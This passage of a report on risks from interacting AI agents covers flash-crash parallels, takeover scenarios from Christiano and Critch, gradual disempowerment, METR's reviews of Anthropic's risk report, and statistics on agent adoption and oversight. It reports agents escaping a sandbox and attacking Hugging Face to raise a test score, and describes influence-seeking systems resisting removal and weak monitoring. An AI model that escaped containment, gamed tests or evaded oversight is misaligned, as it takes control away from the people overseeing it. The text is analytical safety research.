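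Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of the orders came from retail customers. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

The crash did not require a malfunction. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every account that traded the futures and found that high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before. Together, these traders and the market's other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies do not blame high-frequency trading for starting the crash, but accept that it made the crash worse by exploiting temporary imbalances.

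### What circuit breakers changed

The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers, rules that halt all trading after a steep fall. According to the SEC, the old rules applied when the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 10%, 20% or 30% in a day. In 2013 regulators lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13% and 20% and switched to the broader S&P 500. A fall of 7% or 13% now stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the afternoon, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

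Regulators also added a rule that prevents an individual share from trading outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. For most shares the band extends 5% to 20% on each side of the average, so trades at 60% below a recent price should no longer happen.

These rules work because an exchange sees every order and can refuse to carry it out. Purchasing agents that meet in an open environment have no exchange to check their orders. Deciding what should trigger a pause would also be harder. A trading program sends standard orders for standard assets, but an agent built on a language model can email a supplier, cancel a contract and book freight in one afternoon. No single price shows that something is going wrong. Exchanges cancelled some of the trades made during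 the flash crash, but a retailer can't so easily undo an order once the lorries have left.

Language-model agents are slower than trading software, so a chain reaction among purchasing agents would probably take hours or days instead of minutes, which gives people more time to notice. A language-model agent could also recognise that something odd was happening and ask a person, whereas the mutual fund's program ignored prices by design. It might not do so reliably, since the agents tested in AuthorizationBench consulted the user in fewer than a third of runs.

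A firm also can't find such chain reactions by testing only its own agents. In 2025, SIPRI's researchers pointed out that no framework required or enabled AI companies to test how their agents interact with other companies' agents.

### What agents could improve

The same agents could make markets work better. Hadfield and Koh expect them to make it much easier to search for and compare prices. An agent could ask two hundred suppliers for a quote when a human buyer might ask three.

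In the pricing game, this makes undercutting more profitable because more customers notice the lower price and switch. If undercutting earned 20 instead of 14, high prices would last only if δ were at least (20 − 10)/(20 − 6), or about 0.71. This higher threshold would help against sellers who reprice slowly, but it would not be enough against the daily repricing in the earlier example, where δ was 0.99. Even then, a new supplier that the agent found could still break up the arrangement.

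Even an imperfect shopping agent may be worth having. Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which prices fall because agents don't always choose what people want, and in some cases the lower prices more than make up for the agents' mistakes.

Agents might also avoid some of the conflicts that people get into. Two programs that can read each other's code can each commit to cooperating only if the other will. In theory, this allows them to cooperate even if they have never dealt with each other before and never will again. With such a commitment, the retailer's and supplier's agents could have split the $6,000 that their tough limits cost them. These commitments are much harder to make with language models, because nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour by reading its code. Two sales agents could also use such commitments to keep prices high.

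*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of coordination that people would rarely bother with. Two travellers want the same holiday accommodation on the same date. Their agents bid against each other based on what each traveller cares about, such as being near the beach or having good public transport. One agent gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend later on something that matters more to its user. Deals like this could settle many small clashes that people now leave to whoever books first.

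How much each person gains would depend on the quality of their agent. Tomašev and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. They expect agents to negotiate increasingly often, perhaps outpacing people as much as high-frequency traders do today, and warn that this could widen the gaps between users. A small retailer with a cheap agent might lose a little on every order to suppliers that could afford better ones.

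## Is this a new class of risk, and could it become catastrophic?

Forged orders, cartels and market crashes all existed before AI agents. A firm needs to know whether its existing safeguards will still work, so a risk could be called new in kind if safeguards that work on single agents, ordinary software or human organisations fail against it even when people apply them well.

The last condition excludes losses caused by carelessness. If an agent empties an account because nobody set a limit, the lesson is only that firms should set limits. A risk counts as old if any of the three sources provides one adequate safeguard. But a safeguard that cancels the benefit of using agents, such as one human reviewer for every two or three of them, counts as having failed. The test also doesn't measure harm, and old risks can do a great deal of it. The Binance thieves took $6.3 billion mostly with old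 techniques.

Reid and colleagues make a similar distinction. Organisations can manage some failures by extending to agents the practices they have long used to manage imperfect people: give each role the fewest permissions it needs, stop anyone from both starting and approving an important action, keep records, and investigate suppliers. They call other failures "genuinely new" because replacing a person with an agent removes something those practices relied on. Their examples are failures that spread faster than a human can intervene, one flaw copied across a whole population of agents, identities too short-lived for dismissal or liability to matter, and messages between agents that people can no longer follow.

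That comparison is mainly with employees. Computer networks and automated trading resemble agents in other ways, but none of the three precedents has all six features in the table.

| Feature of agents | Companies | Computer networks | Automated trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human approves each action | Partly: staff often act alone, but they are human | Yes | Yes |
| Authority passes through ordinary text | Yes | Rarely | No |
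| Many identical copies | No | Yes | Partly |
| Machine speed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Short-lived identities | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Failures with no single faulty part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### The case that nothing here is new

Many security specialists think people exaggerate how new these risks are. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through the access they inherit. An agent works through an account and can normally do only what that account allows. If it deletes a database, somebody gave the account permission to delete it, and a careless employee or a thief with the password could have done the same.

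Lorica (2026), in *The model may not be your biggest risk*, applies this reasoning to the Hugging Face intrusion. He writes that calling the agents "rogue" explains little, because OpenAI had switched off safety filters and its network isolation was weaker than the test assumed. He argues that a mediocre model with broad permission to change things can be more dangerous than a stronger one that is tightly contained.

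In much of the other evidence, including AISI's test and *Agents of Chaos*, the agents had more access than they needed. Emily's agent, for example, could archive emails that it only needed to read. Least privilege (giving each account only the permissions its job requires), separation of duties and regular audits would probably have prevented most of this harm.

The software consultancy Zartis extends the argument to failures between agents. Engineers who run large networks of programs have spent thirty years stopping one faulty part from bringing down the rest. They cut off a failing component, save progress so that work can restart from a good point, limit which parts connect, and trace each request through every program that handles it. Zartis expects the same fixes to work on agents. Ed Williams of the security company LevelBlue makes a related case about cyberattacks in TechRadar's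 *Why AI is accelerating old cyber risks, not creating new ones*. Both companies have a commercial interest in recommending familiar remedies, but the remedies could still work. A firm that thinks the danger is unprecedented may wait for new tools instead of removing unnecessary permissions now.

### How the six features fare

The sceptics are largely right that acting without human approval is not new. Firms have always let staff spend up to a limit, and trading programs place orders that no person has approved. A limit that the payment system enforces works on an agent as well as on a clerk, as long as the agent can't get around it. But few clerks look for ways around their controls, while by Lorica's own account, OpenAI's models reportedly exploited a previously unknown software flaw to leave their sandbox. Mannix (2026), in *Why AI agents are like staff you can’t trust*, concludes that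 risk managers need a more adversarial approach. Security teams already plan for hostile insiders, so the problem is old, but the number and skill of the agents make it harder.

Passing authority through text is also less new than it looks. Language models can't reliably separate commands from data, but people also receive orders and information through the same channels, so a forged email from the boss can fool an accounts department. Companies respond by phoning the boss to check and capping what one person can pay, and both measures work for agents. The law doesn't need a new idea of delegation either. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) explains that a delegate acting for a principal exercises a right the principal already holds and needs no right of its own.

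Identical copies have no equivalent in a workforce, as Reid and colleagues say, but they do in computing. Woods (2025) cites the failure of Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025, when one breakdown disabled many services that seemed unrelated. Microsoft's cloud and the network company Cloudflare also had outages within about a month. The remedy is to avoid depending on one supplier.

Copies do more damage to separation of duties, one of the sceptics' main remedies. The Gradient Institute points out that when identical agents fail together, it can look like agreement. Every agent reaches the same wrong conclusion with confidence, and the person watching believes that several agents have checked the work. Suppose each of two checkers misses a share m of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

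m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each checker misses 10% of errors (m = 10%), two independent checkers together miss 1%. If their misses are partly correlated (ρ = 0.5), they miss 5.5%. Two identical checkers miss 10%, so the second adds nothing. Using a different model as the checker helps only if it makes different mistakes. Lupinacci and colleagues found that models from different developers can share a weakness, so switching developers may not be enough. A human checker would be more independent but slower, and evidence from Claude Code suggests that human checkers are not very attentive. When checkers make the same mistakes, adding a second one loses much of its value as a safeguard, even when a firm applies it properly.

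Machine speed passes the test only in some settings. Stock exchanges dealt with it through automatic pauses. A firm can do the same with its own agents, and a marketplace operator with the agents in its marketplace, but nobody can pause every agent in an open environment.

The same is true of short-lived identities. An agent may exist for only one job, so the threat of dismissal does not deter it. Shell companies and throwaway email accounts pose a similar problem, and the answer is to hold the people behind them responsible. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent. That works if the retailer can find out who the party is, which may not be possible on the open internet.

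Sceptics have the most difficulty explaining failures with no single faulty part. For example, two sales agents can keep prices high without an agreement, using only their permission to set prices. Limiting each agent to the permissions it needs (least privilege) would not prevent this, because the business cannot run without that one. Splitting tasks and approvals between different parties (separation of duties) gives no protection when every reviewer would approve the action, and an audit of either agent would find it behaving properly. Regulators have dealt with some failures of this kind through market-wide rules, but those rules need an authority that can enforce them.

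Inside one organisation, then, the sceptics are mostly right, apart from the weakness of identical checkers. The case that the risk is new is stronger for agents from different organisations with no common authority over them. Each familiar remedy there needs something that another feature of the situation removes: human double-checking is too slow, tracing needs access to other firms' records, and a pause needs someone able to impose it. The claim that ordinary security would cover most failures is probably true by number of incidents, but it might not prevent most of the harm, because a few failures could cause nearly all of it.

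### Correlated automation failure

In the three arguments that follow, a catastrophe is harm from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over its future. All three assume that AI systems do much of the world's work, which is more than agents do today.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano set out one of them in *What failure looks like* (2019). The slower of the two problems he describes is that machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals we can measure than goals we care about. Police forces might reduce reported crime by hiding crimes, for example, and companies might raise profits by manipulating customers. People would notice that something was wrong but find it increasingly hard to correct, because the corrections would also depend on automated systems pursuing measurable goals.

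The faster problem could begin in that world:

1. Developers train huge numbers of systems and keep the ones that perform well.
2. Some of these systems seek influence for its own sake. They perform well too, because being useful is a good way to gain influence, so tests do not remove them.
3. Society comes to depend on automated companies, police and armies. Small failures occur, but fixing the underlying problem is expensive and no clear warning forces anyone to do it.
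4. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes a few systems to fail. The disruption puts other systems in conditions unlike their training, so they fail as well.
5. The influence-seeking systems now gain more from controlling what comes next than from continuing to behave, and people can no longer remove them.

This is both a cascade and a correlated failure. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said that people could not simply reverse course after handing work to, say, 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way to get the work done and the system they had built would be powerful enough to stop them. In a later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he added that companies may automate the work of understanding a field and applying AI to it. At present, that work forces people to learn how their systems operate.

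The second step is the most doubtful. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers. One reason to worry is that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its developers intended is a narrow target. But developers improve systems gradually, so they might get one that behaves roughly as intended before any system is sophisticated enough to seek influence successfully. He still thinks influence-seeking is very plausible by default.

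Without that step, brittle systems could still fail together and cause a terrible accident, but people might eventually rebuild. Christiano says the key difference from an ordinary disaster is that powerful influence-seeking systems remain afterwards. Recent incidents give this step only weak support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a better test score, which looks more like his slower problem.

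The early replies disputed the story's scope more than its logic. Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, listed five other scenarios and worried that one vivid account would make readers forget the rest. In one, AI-run companies merge because they don't have the difficulties people have in coordinating, until a single AI controls a country's economy. Christiano thought this would worsen his scenario without changing its outline. Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, objected that Christiano's wording made the outcome sound too peaceful. He argued that any effective army would be automated by then, so a conflict would involve military force that humans could not resist.

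### The production web

Christiano's faster scenario depends on AI systems that seek influence. Andrew Critch tries to describe a failure without such systems in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his main story, software firms sell AI assistants that help managers make decisions. The assistants are good enough to replace most managers, and companies that don't use them fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade increasingly with one another because they close deals faster. Eventually these companies, which Critch calls the "production web", need nothing from human-run firms.

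The companies sell people so many cheap goods that it is hard to prove in court that they do harm, and regulators can't keep up. By the time people agree that the companies are not serving human interests, everyone depends on their facilities, which are well defended. The companies keep producing until they have used up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

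Critch also tells the story with engineers replaced before managers, and with banks that automate instead of being bypassed, and the ending is the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who leads. In the production web, competition keeps the process going whichever firm takes each step, so correcting one company's AI wouldn't stop it. Critch wants both better-behaved AI and rules that reduce the pressure to compete.

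Commenters on his post challenged its most doubtful step. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the assistants in the story fail to serve their own users, which is the ordinary problem of making one AI do what its owner wants. If that were solved, she said, people could ask their AI systems to work out how to cooperate. Christiano asked at what point a company whose AI served its shareholders would use its resources against them, and why an AI chief executive that saw disaster coming wouldn't tell the board. He also thought that looking after people would take very little of such an economy's resources.

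Critch answered that the board would already have told the AI to stop consulting it, because consultation slowed the company down. Every board might wish that the others would stop giving their AIs this instruction, but none could risk going first. He agreed that caring for people would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early period, when the least careful companies could quickly outgrow the rest.

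A lot depends on how much consulting people slows a company's growth. Suppose firms that never consult people grow by 10% a year. A firm that starts at the same size but loses one percentage point of growth to consultation will be 9% smaller than they are after ten years. If it loses five points, it will be 37% smaller, a gap that would take fifty years to develop with a one-point loss. Governments could probably correct the smaller disadvantage through taxes or regulation, but the larger one would put every firm that consults people under pressure within a few years. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

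### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument from companies to whole societies. It observes that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need soldiers and taxpayers. If AI could do these jobs better or more cheaply, each institution would have an incentive to use it, and would then have less reason to respond to human wishes.

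The changes would reinforce one another. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' work, and those companies could use their wealth to influence the law. People could lose influence without any AI seeking power or breaking an instruction, and without a moment at which they clearly lose control. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this loss could still become permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe.

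The doubtful step in this argument is the claim that people who are no longer needed will lose their power. Retired people do little paid work, yet they keep much of their influence through votes and property. Citizens might keep theirs the same way, with AI advisers to help them defend it. But retired people live in societies that still need other humans, and votes protect people only while officials and soldiers respect the results.

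Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied when the paper appeared that this kind of failure seemed implausible if developers could make each AI system follow its designers' intentions without much expense or effort. He was more worried that a few people would use obedient AI to seize power. Kosoy and Christiano made a similar objection to Critch's argument that this kind of failure was likely. The objection is reasonable, because an AI that truly served its user would warn them that they were losing influence. But a warning may not be enough, because people often fail to solve a collective problem they understand when each of them would lose out by acting alone.

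### The case against fully autonomous agents

One response to such dangers is to avoid building the most independent agents, as Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) advocate in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They worked at Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked the following year.

Mitchell and colleagues' scale has five levels. At the first, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths; at the third, it decides how to use a tool; and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can do this "beyond predefined constraints", and argue that such an agent could override human control.

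They reached this view by collecting claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, then considering how more autonomy would affect values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. They also found benefits. For example, a more autonomous assistant can be more helpful because it needs less guidance. But they concluded that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance. Their classification is based on reasoning rather than measurements of harm, so it cannot show how quickly risk rises from one level of autonomy to the next.

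Their definition of full autonomy also fits delegation chains poorly. The retailer's purchasing agents use fixed tools and write no code, so a ban on fully autonomous agents would not affect them, even though no human approves what they do. Coding agents routinely write and run new code, but whether the ban covers them depends on what counts as a predefined constraint. Keeping a person in control may also protect less than it seems to, since the testers in Anthropic's study let most of the dangerous commands through.

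Pattison and colleagues make the opposing case, arguing that people would lose agents that could compare prices, challenge unfair charges and give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers and brokers. They want online platforms to restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms, and by the least restrictive means. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Pattison and colleagues defend agents that stay within what their users are entitled to do. The two sides disagree about who should have to make the case, the people who want to use an agent or the people who want to stop it.

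### METR's reviews of Anthropic's models

None of this shows that today's models could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that they are unlikely to. It says that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) The report also acknowledges that the models might be better at acting covertly or recognising tests than Anthropic believes, and that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

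In October, METR published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

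The review was fairly light. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. It removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

A finding that risk is low because models have limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November, considered the danger that AI could speed up AI research. METR had much greater access to private data this time, and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed an early warning threshold. Both reviews cover a single company's models, so they provide little evidence about what agents from thousands of firms might do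 together.

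## How many such agents are at work today?

Nobody has a full count of the agents now at work. Official statistics mostly count firms that use AI of any kind, which is a much larger group than firms whose agents act alone or instruct one another. Surveys and headlines often merge four quantities:

- firms that use any agent
- agents that act without prior human approval
- agents that instruct other agents inside one firm
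- agents that take instructions from another firm's agents

The retailer's restocking purchase involves all four. If a survey asked whether it used AI, the retailer would answer yes, but so would a shop that writes its adverts with a chatbot, which involves none of the four.

### Firms that use AI, and firms that use agents

In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten employees use AI, up from 26% in 2025, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The UK's Office for National Statistics found that 35% of firms that size used AI in June 2026, up from 12% in late 2023. Across the European Union, Eurostat put the share at 20% in 2025, ranging from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*.

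American figures look lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that the share of firms using AI stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. TechInformed, summarising a government working paper, gives just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026. But the American survey includes the smallest employers, which the three European figures leave out, and more than half of American firms have fewer than five employees.

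The wording of the question matters even more than the size of the firms. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions". A factory that used AI only to write job adverts could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, found that reported use in manufacturing was 159% higher under the new wording. (The old question also listed "virtual agents" among its examples of AI, a term that usually means customer-service chatbots.)

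Results also depend on who answers and how researchers weight the answers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers. If all of those firms used AI and no others did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% counted by firm and 56% weighted by employment. The figures in the table all describe the United States in late 2025 or the first weeks of 2026.

| Who answered, and about what | How the researchers counted | Result |
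|---|---|---|
| Firms, on AI in producing goods or services | Each firm equally | About 10% |
| Firms, on AI in any business function | Each firm equally | 18% |
| Firms, on AI in any business function | By number of employees | 32% |
| Workers, on generative AI in their own job | Each worker equally | 41% |
| Senior executives, on any AI in their firm | By number of employees | 78% |

Allen considers 18% the best estimate of the share of firms that have adopted AI, and 78% a good upper bound on the share of workers who could have access to it. He suspects executives may feel some pressure to report that they use AI.

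None of these headline figures separates agents from other AI. The ONS counts a firm as an AI user if it uses any technology on a list that includes large language models, image processing and robotics. Its statisticians acknowledge that this treats light and deep use alike, and they are exploring a measure of "agentic workflows". For now, their closest indicator of agent use is a question about how heavily firms use AI. Among AI users with ten or more staff, 10% said they used it extensively, or about 3.5% of all firms that size.

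One official survey, *AI Adoption Research* (2026), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry (DSIT), did cover agents. Interviewers telephoned 3,500 businesses with at least five employees between February and May 2025. They found that 16% used AI and that 7% of those used "agentic AI", the least common technology on the list, which implies that about 1% of firms used it. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on only about 45 businesses, 7% of the 645 AI users interviewed. The people interviewed were also those responsible for technology, who might not know what other employees were using.

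The bigger problem is the survey's age, since most of today's agent products appeared or improved greatly after it. Its successor, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), came out at the end of October and is the place to start for a current British figure. The share has almost certainly risen. If a quarter of the British firms that now use AI used agents, for example, that would be about 9% of firms with ten or more staff. In October, OpenAI reported that agent use was growing across Europe but still trailed other markets (Hale, 2026, *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic*), though a company that sells agents has a reason to publicise such growth.

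American data suggest that purchasing will not be among the first functions to change. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) drew on about 117,000 responses to the Census Bureau's survey and found that firms were least likely to use AI in sourcing, production and distribution. Sales and marketing was the most common use, reported by 52% of adopters. Two-thirds of adopters used AI only to help people with their tasks, not to take any over. About 10% of the businesses contacted responded, so firms interested in AI may be overrepresented, but it's hard to see why that would make sourcing rank so low.

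### Agents that act without approval

Surveys of managers are a poor way to learn how closely people supervise agents. In DSIT's survey, 84% of firms using AI reported at least some human input or checking, and 2% reported none. But the question covered every kind of AI and did not distinguish between approving an action beforehand and glancing at the result afterwards.

Usage records are better, and Anthropic has published the most detailed ones. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed each "turn" in Claude Code, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

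That length then fell somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic's researchers suggest that this changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence, because a faster model or an agent that divides the work among subagents finishes the same job sooner. The rise shows that a few people were giving the agent much longer jobs, while most turns stayed under a minute.

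People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. This is still a form of oversight, but many actions take effect before anyone has judged them.

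Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of them, and no other field for more than a few percent. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%), presumably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps.

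The 73% is probably too high. Claude classified the actions, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved. This suggests that at least a quarter of the actions had no human involvement. That estimate is uncertain because some of the actions came from tests, and a customer's staff may have reviewed others at a point Anthropic couldn't see. A human can also be involved without approving an action first, so the share of actions taken without prior approval could be well above a quarter.

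Anthropic's more recent *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, but does not give turn length. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The study left out sessions that run with no person at the keyboard, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Those sessions are the most likely to be unsupervised, so the typical session in the study was probably more closely supervised than the typical session overall.

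By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with all permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. About half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Both figures predate August's switch to automated review by default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for new sessions in most of its other apps on individual and team plans, extending unsupervised action well beyond programming. Most new sessions on those plans probably now include some unsupervised actions, though Anthropic has not given a figure.

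People still direct much of the work, even at companies that build the models. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Agents could still be doing a great deal unsupervised, because an engineer can steer a change by correcting the agent once, after it has edited thirty files on its own.

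Outside software, firms seem to give agents less autonomy. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) cites a survey of practitioners in which 68% limited their agents to ten steps or fewer before a human stepped in. In consultations that Reid and colleagues held in mid-2026, companies mostly used productivity agents internally, where staff could review the output, and gave customer-facing agents narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering queries from a handbook.

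### What 177,000 tools reveal

Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, counted tools instead of agents. Agents act only through tools, so the tools that developers publish and install give some idea of what agents can do. He looked at public Model Context Protocol servers, which are small programs that each offer agents one or more tools.

The study worked in four steps:

1. Stein collected 73,338 possible servers from the code-hosting site GitHub and a registry called Smithery, covering November 2024 to February 2026.
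2. A language model removed entries that were not real servers or did not describe their tools. This left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools.
3. The model sorted the tools into those that read data, those that analyse it, and "action" tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen people with postgraduate training in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.
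4. To estimate use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to monthly download records.

Action tools made up 36% of the tools that developers published, but their share of downloads rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months. Among servers published by registered companies, it rose from 21% to 71%. General-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, drove most of the increase. The number of public tools grew about 36-fold in the year to February 2026.

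As in Anthropic's data, most of this was software work, with servers for software and IT accounting for 90% of downloads. Most action tools supported occupations with medium stakes, such as computer administration. Even in high-stakes fields, the tools tended to do the less serious parts of the job. For example, medical tools could process images but not authorise prescriptions. Finance was the main exception, with many more action tools than expected given the stakes of its occupations.

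The rise from 27% to 65% is estimated from downloads, so it may not reflect what agents actually did. A download records only that someone installed a server, and Stein had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on it. Suppose a server offers one tool for reading a calendar and nine for changing it. A person who installs it only to check appointments is counted as using all ten tools, nine of them action tools. A developer who sets up a coding agent on a new virtual machine may also install the same server again, which adds another download. Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

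The count also leaves out tools that companies build for themselves, ready-made connections inside chatbots, and servers that people reach over the internet without installing anything. Stein therefore treats it as a lower bound on what agents can do. The list of tools doesn't show how agents use general-purpose tools, since the same browser tool can read the news or pay an invoice. It also doesn't show whether a person approves each action, because that depends on how someone has configured the agent. The trend is good evidence that developers increasingly want agents that can change things, but much weaker evidence of how many changes agents make unsupervised.

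### Agents that instruct other agents inside one firm

No official survey reports how many firms have agents that instruct other agents. The most direct evidence comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups that sell agents. They found that companies often had several agents but rarely designed them to coordinate.

The exception was coding, where agents such as Claude Code do create subagents, though how often is unclear. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, testing code and orchestrating agents or automated pipelines were together the main purpose of only 5%. But sessions mainly for building or repairing something could also have used subagents, and the sample did not include sessions with no user present, where orchestration may be more common.

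Some customer-service systems also look like delegation chains but carry less risk. One agent reads a query, hands it to a specialist agent, usually with the whole conversation, and then stops working on it. Often only one agent is active at a time. Because the specialist sees what the customer wrote, details like the departure city in the Sydney booking are less likely to be lost.

Agents can also affect one another even if no one has connected them. Reid and colleagues point out that two employees' assistants may use the same document, calendar or codebase. If one assistant writes "move the launch to Friday" in a project plan and another reads it and reschedules the deliveries, the second has in effect taken an instruction from the first. A manager would probably still say that the company doesn't run a multi-agent system, so agents likely influence each other at more firms than would report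 it.

The consultations are informative but narrow. Reid and colleagues, whose work was commissioned by Australia's government, thank ten people by name for advice on industry practice and call their findings a snapshot of a fast-moving market. Ten well-placed people would probably have noticed if large companies were routinely linking agents across departments, but they could easily have missed a few early examples. Even the start-ups, which can take more risk, mostly sell tightly limited agents.

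### Agents that deal with other firms' agents

Evidence is weakest for agents that take instructions from other firms' agents. It is easier to find examples of agents contacting each other, as when a customer's agent asks a shop's agent for a refund, than of one instructing another, as when a supplier's agent tells a shipping firm's agent to collect a pallet. No public statistics separate the two or measure how often either happens.

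Consumers may be creating more of this contact than companies. According to Reid and colleagues, OpenClaw, the software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, and a similar system called Hermes pursue open-ended requests with a lot of freedom. An employee normally needs permission from the company's risk staff to connect such an agent to customer accounts, but a person at home can simply install one. These agents have started to use services that companies built for human customers, so a firm can end up dealing with outside agents without having decided to. Business surveys don't count agents that people run at home.

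The membership of Moltbook, a social network for agents that opened in January 2026, does not show how many agents were acting independently. The site soon listed about 1.5 million agents, many running on OpenClaw, which seemed to be interacting on a large scale with no common authority over them. But in *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security company Wiz reported that only about 17,000 people owned these agents, an average of 88 each, and that anyone could register huge numbers automatically. The site also had no way to check whether an agent or a person had written a post, so some of the most striking conversations may have been people pretending to be agents.

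Agents that shop and pay would matter more to the retailer. Stein counted 47 public servers with tools for making payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026, and found a trend towards tools for paying in cryptocurrency. That is a 34-fold increase, but public tools of every kind grew 36-fold over the same period, so payment tools seem to have grown along with the rest of the market. The count includes servers whether or not anyone has used them to pay for anything.

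Usage records suggest that shopping was still a small part of agents' activity in early 2026. E-commerce and finance each made up no more than a few percent of the actions in Anthropic's sample. One group of agents placed cryptocurrency trades with little human direction, but Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Other agents made restaurant reservations while following people's instructions closely. The AI search company Perplexity has a browser agent that can book flights, but most of its users used it for productivity and learning, according to work by Yang and colleagues (2025) that Anthropic cites.

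A payment to a shop's website involves a second agent only if the shop has one. In Walmart's automated negotiations, people still act for the suppliers. Chains like the retailer's, where agents on both sides commit their firms and no person approves the deal, may exist, but there is no good evidence that they are common.

### The best figures for each quantity

| Quantity | Best evidence | Source | Quality |
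|---|---|---|---|
| Firms that use any agent | About 1% of UK firms with at least five employees, in early 2025 | DSIT | Official and weighted to represent UK firms, but nearly two years old and based on about 45 firms with agents |
| Agents that act without prior approval | A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks off by mid-2026; about 27% of actions by other companies' agents showed no sign of a human in early 2026 | Anthropic | Large samples of real use, but from one developer and mostly from software work |
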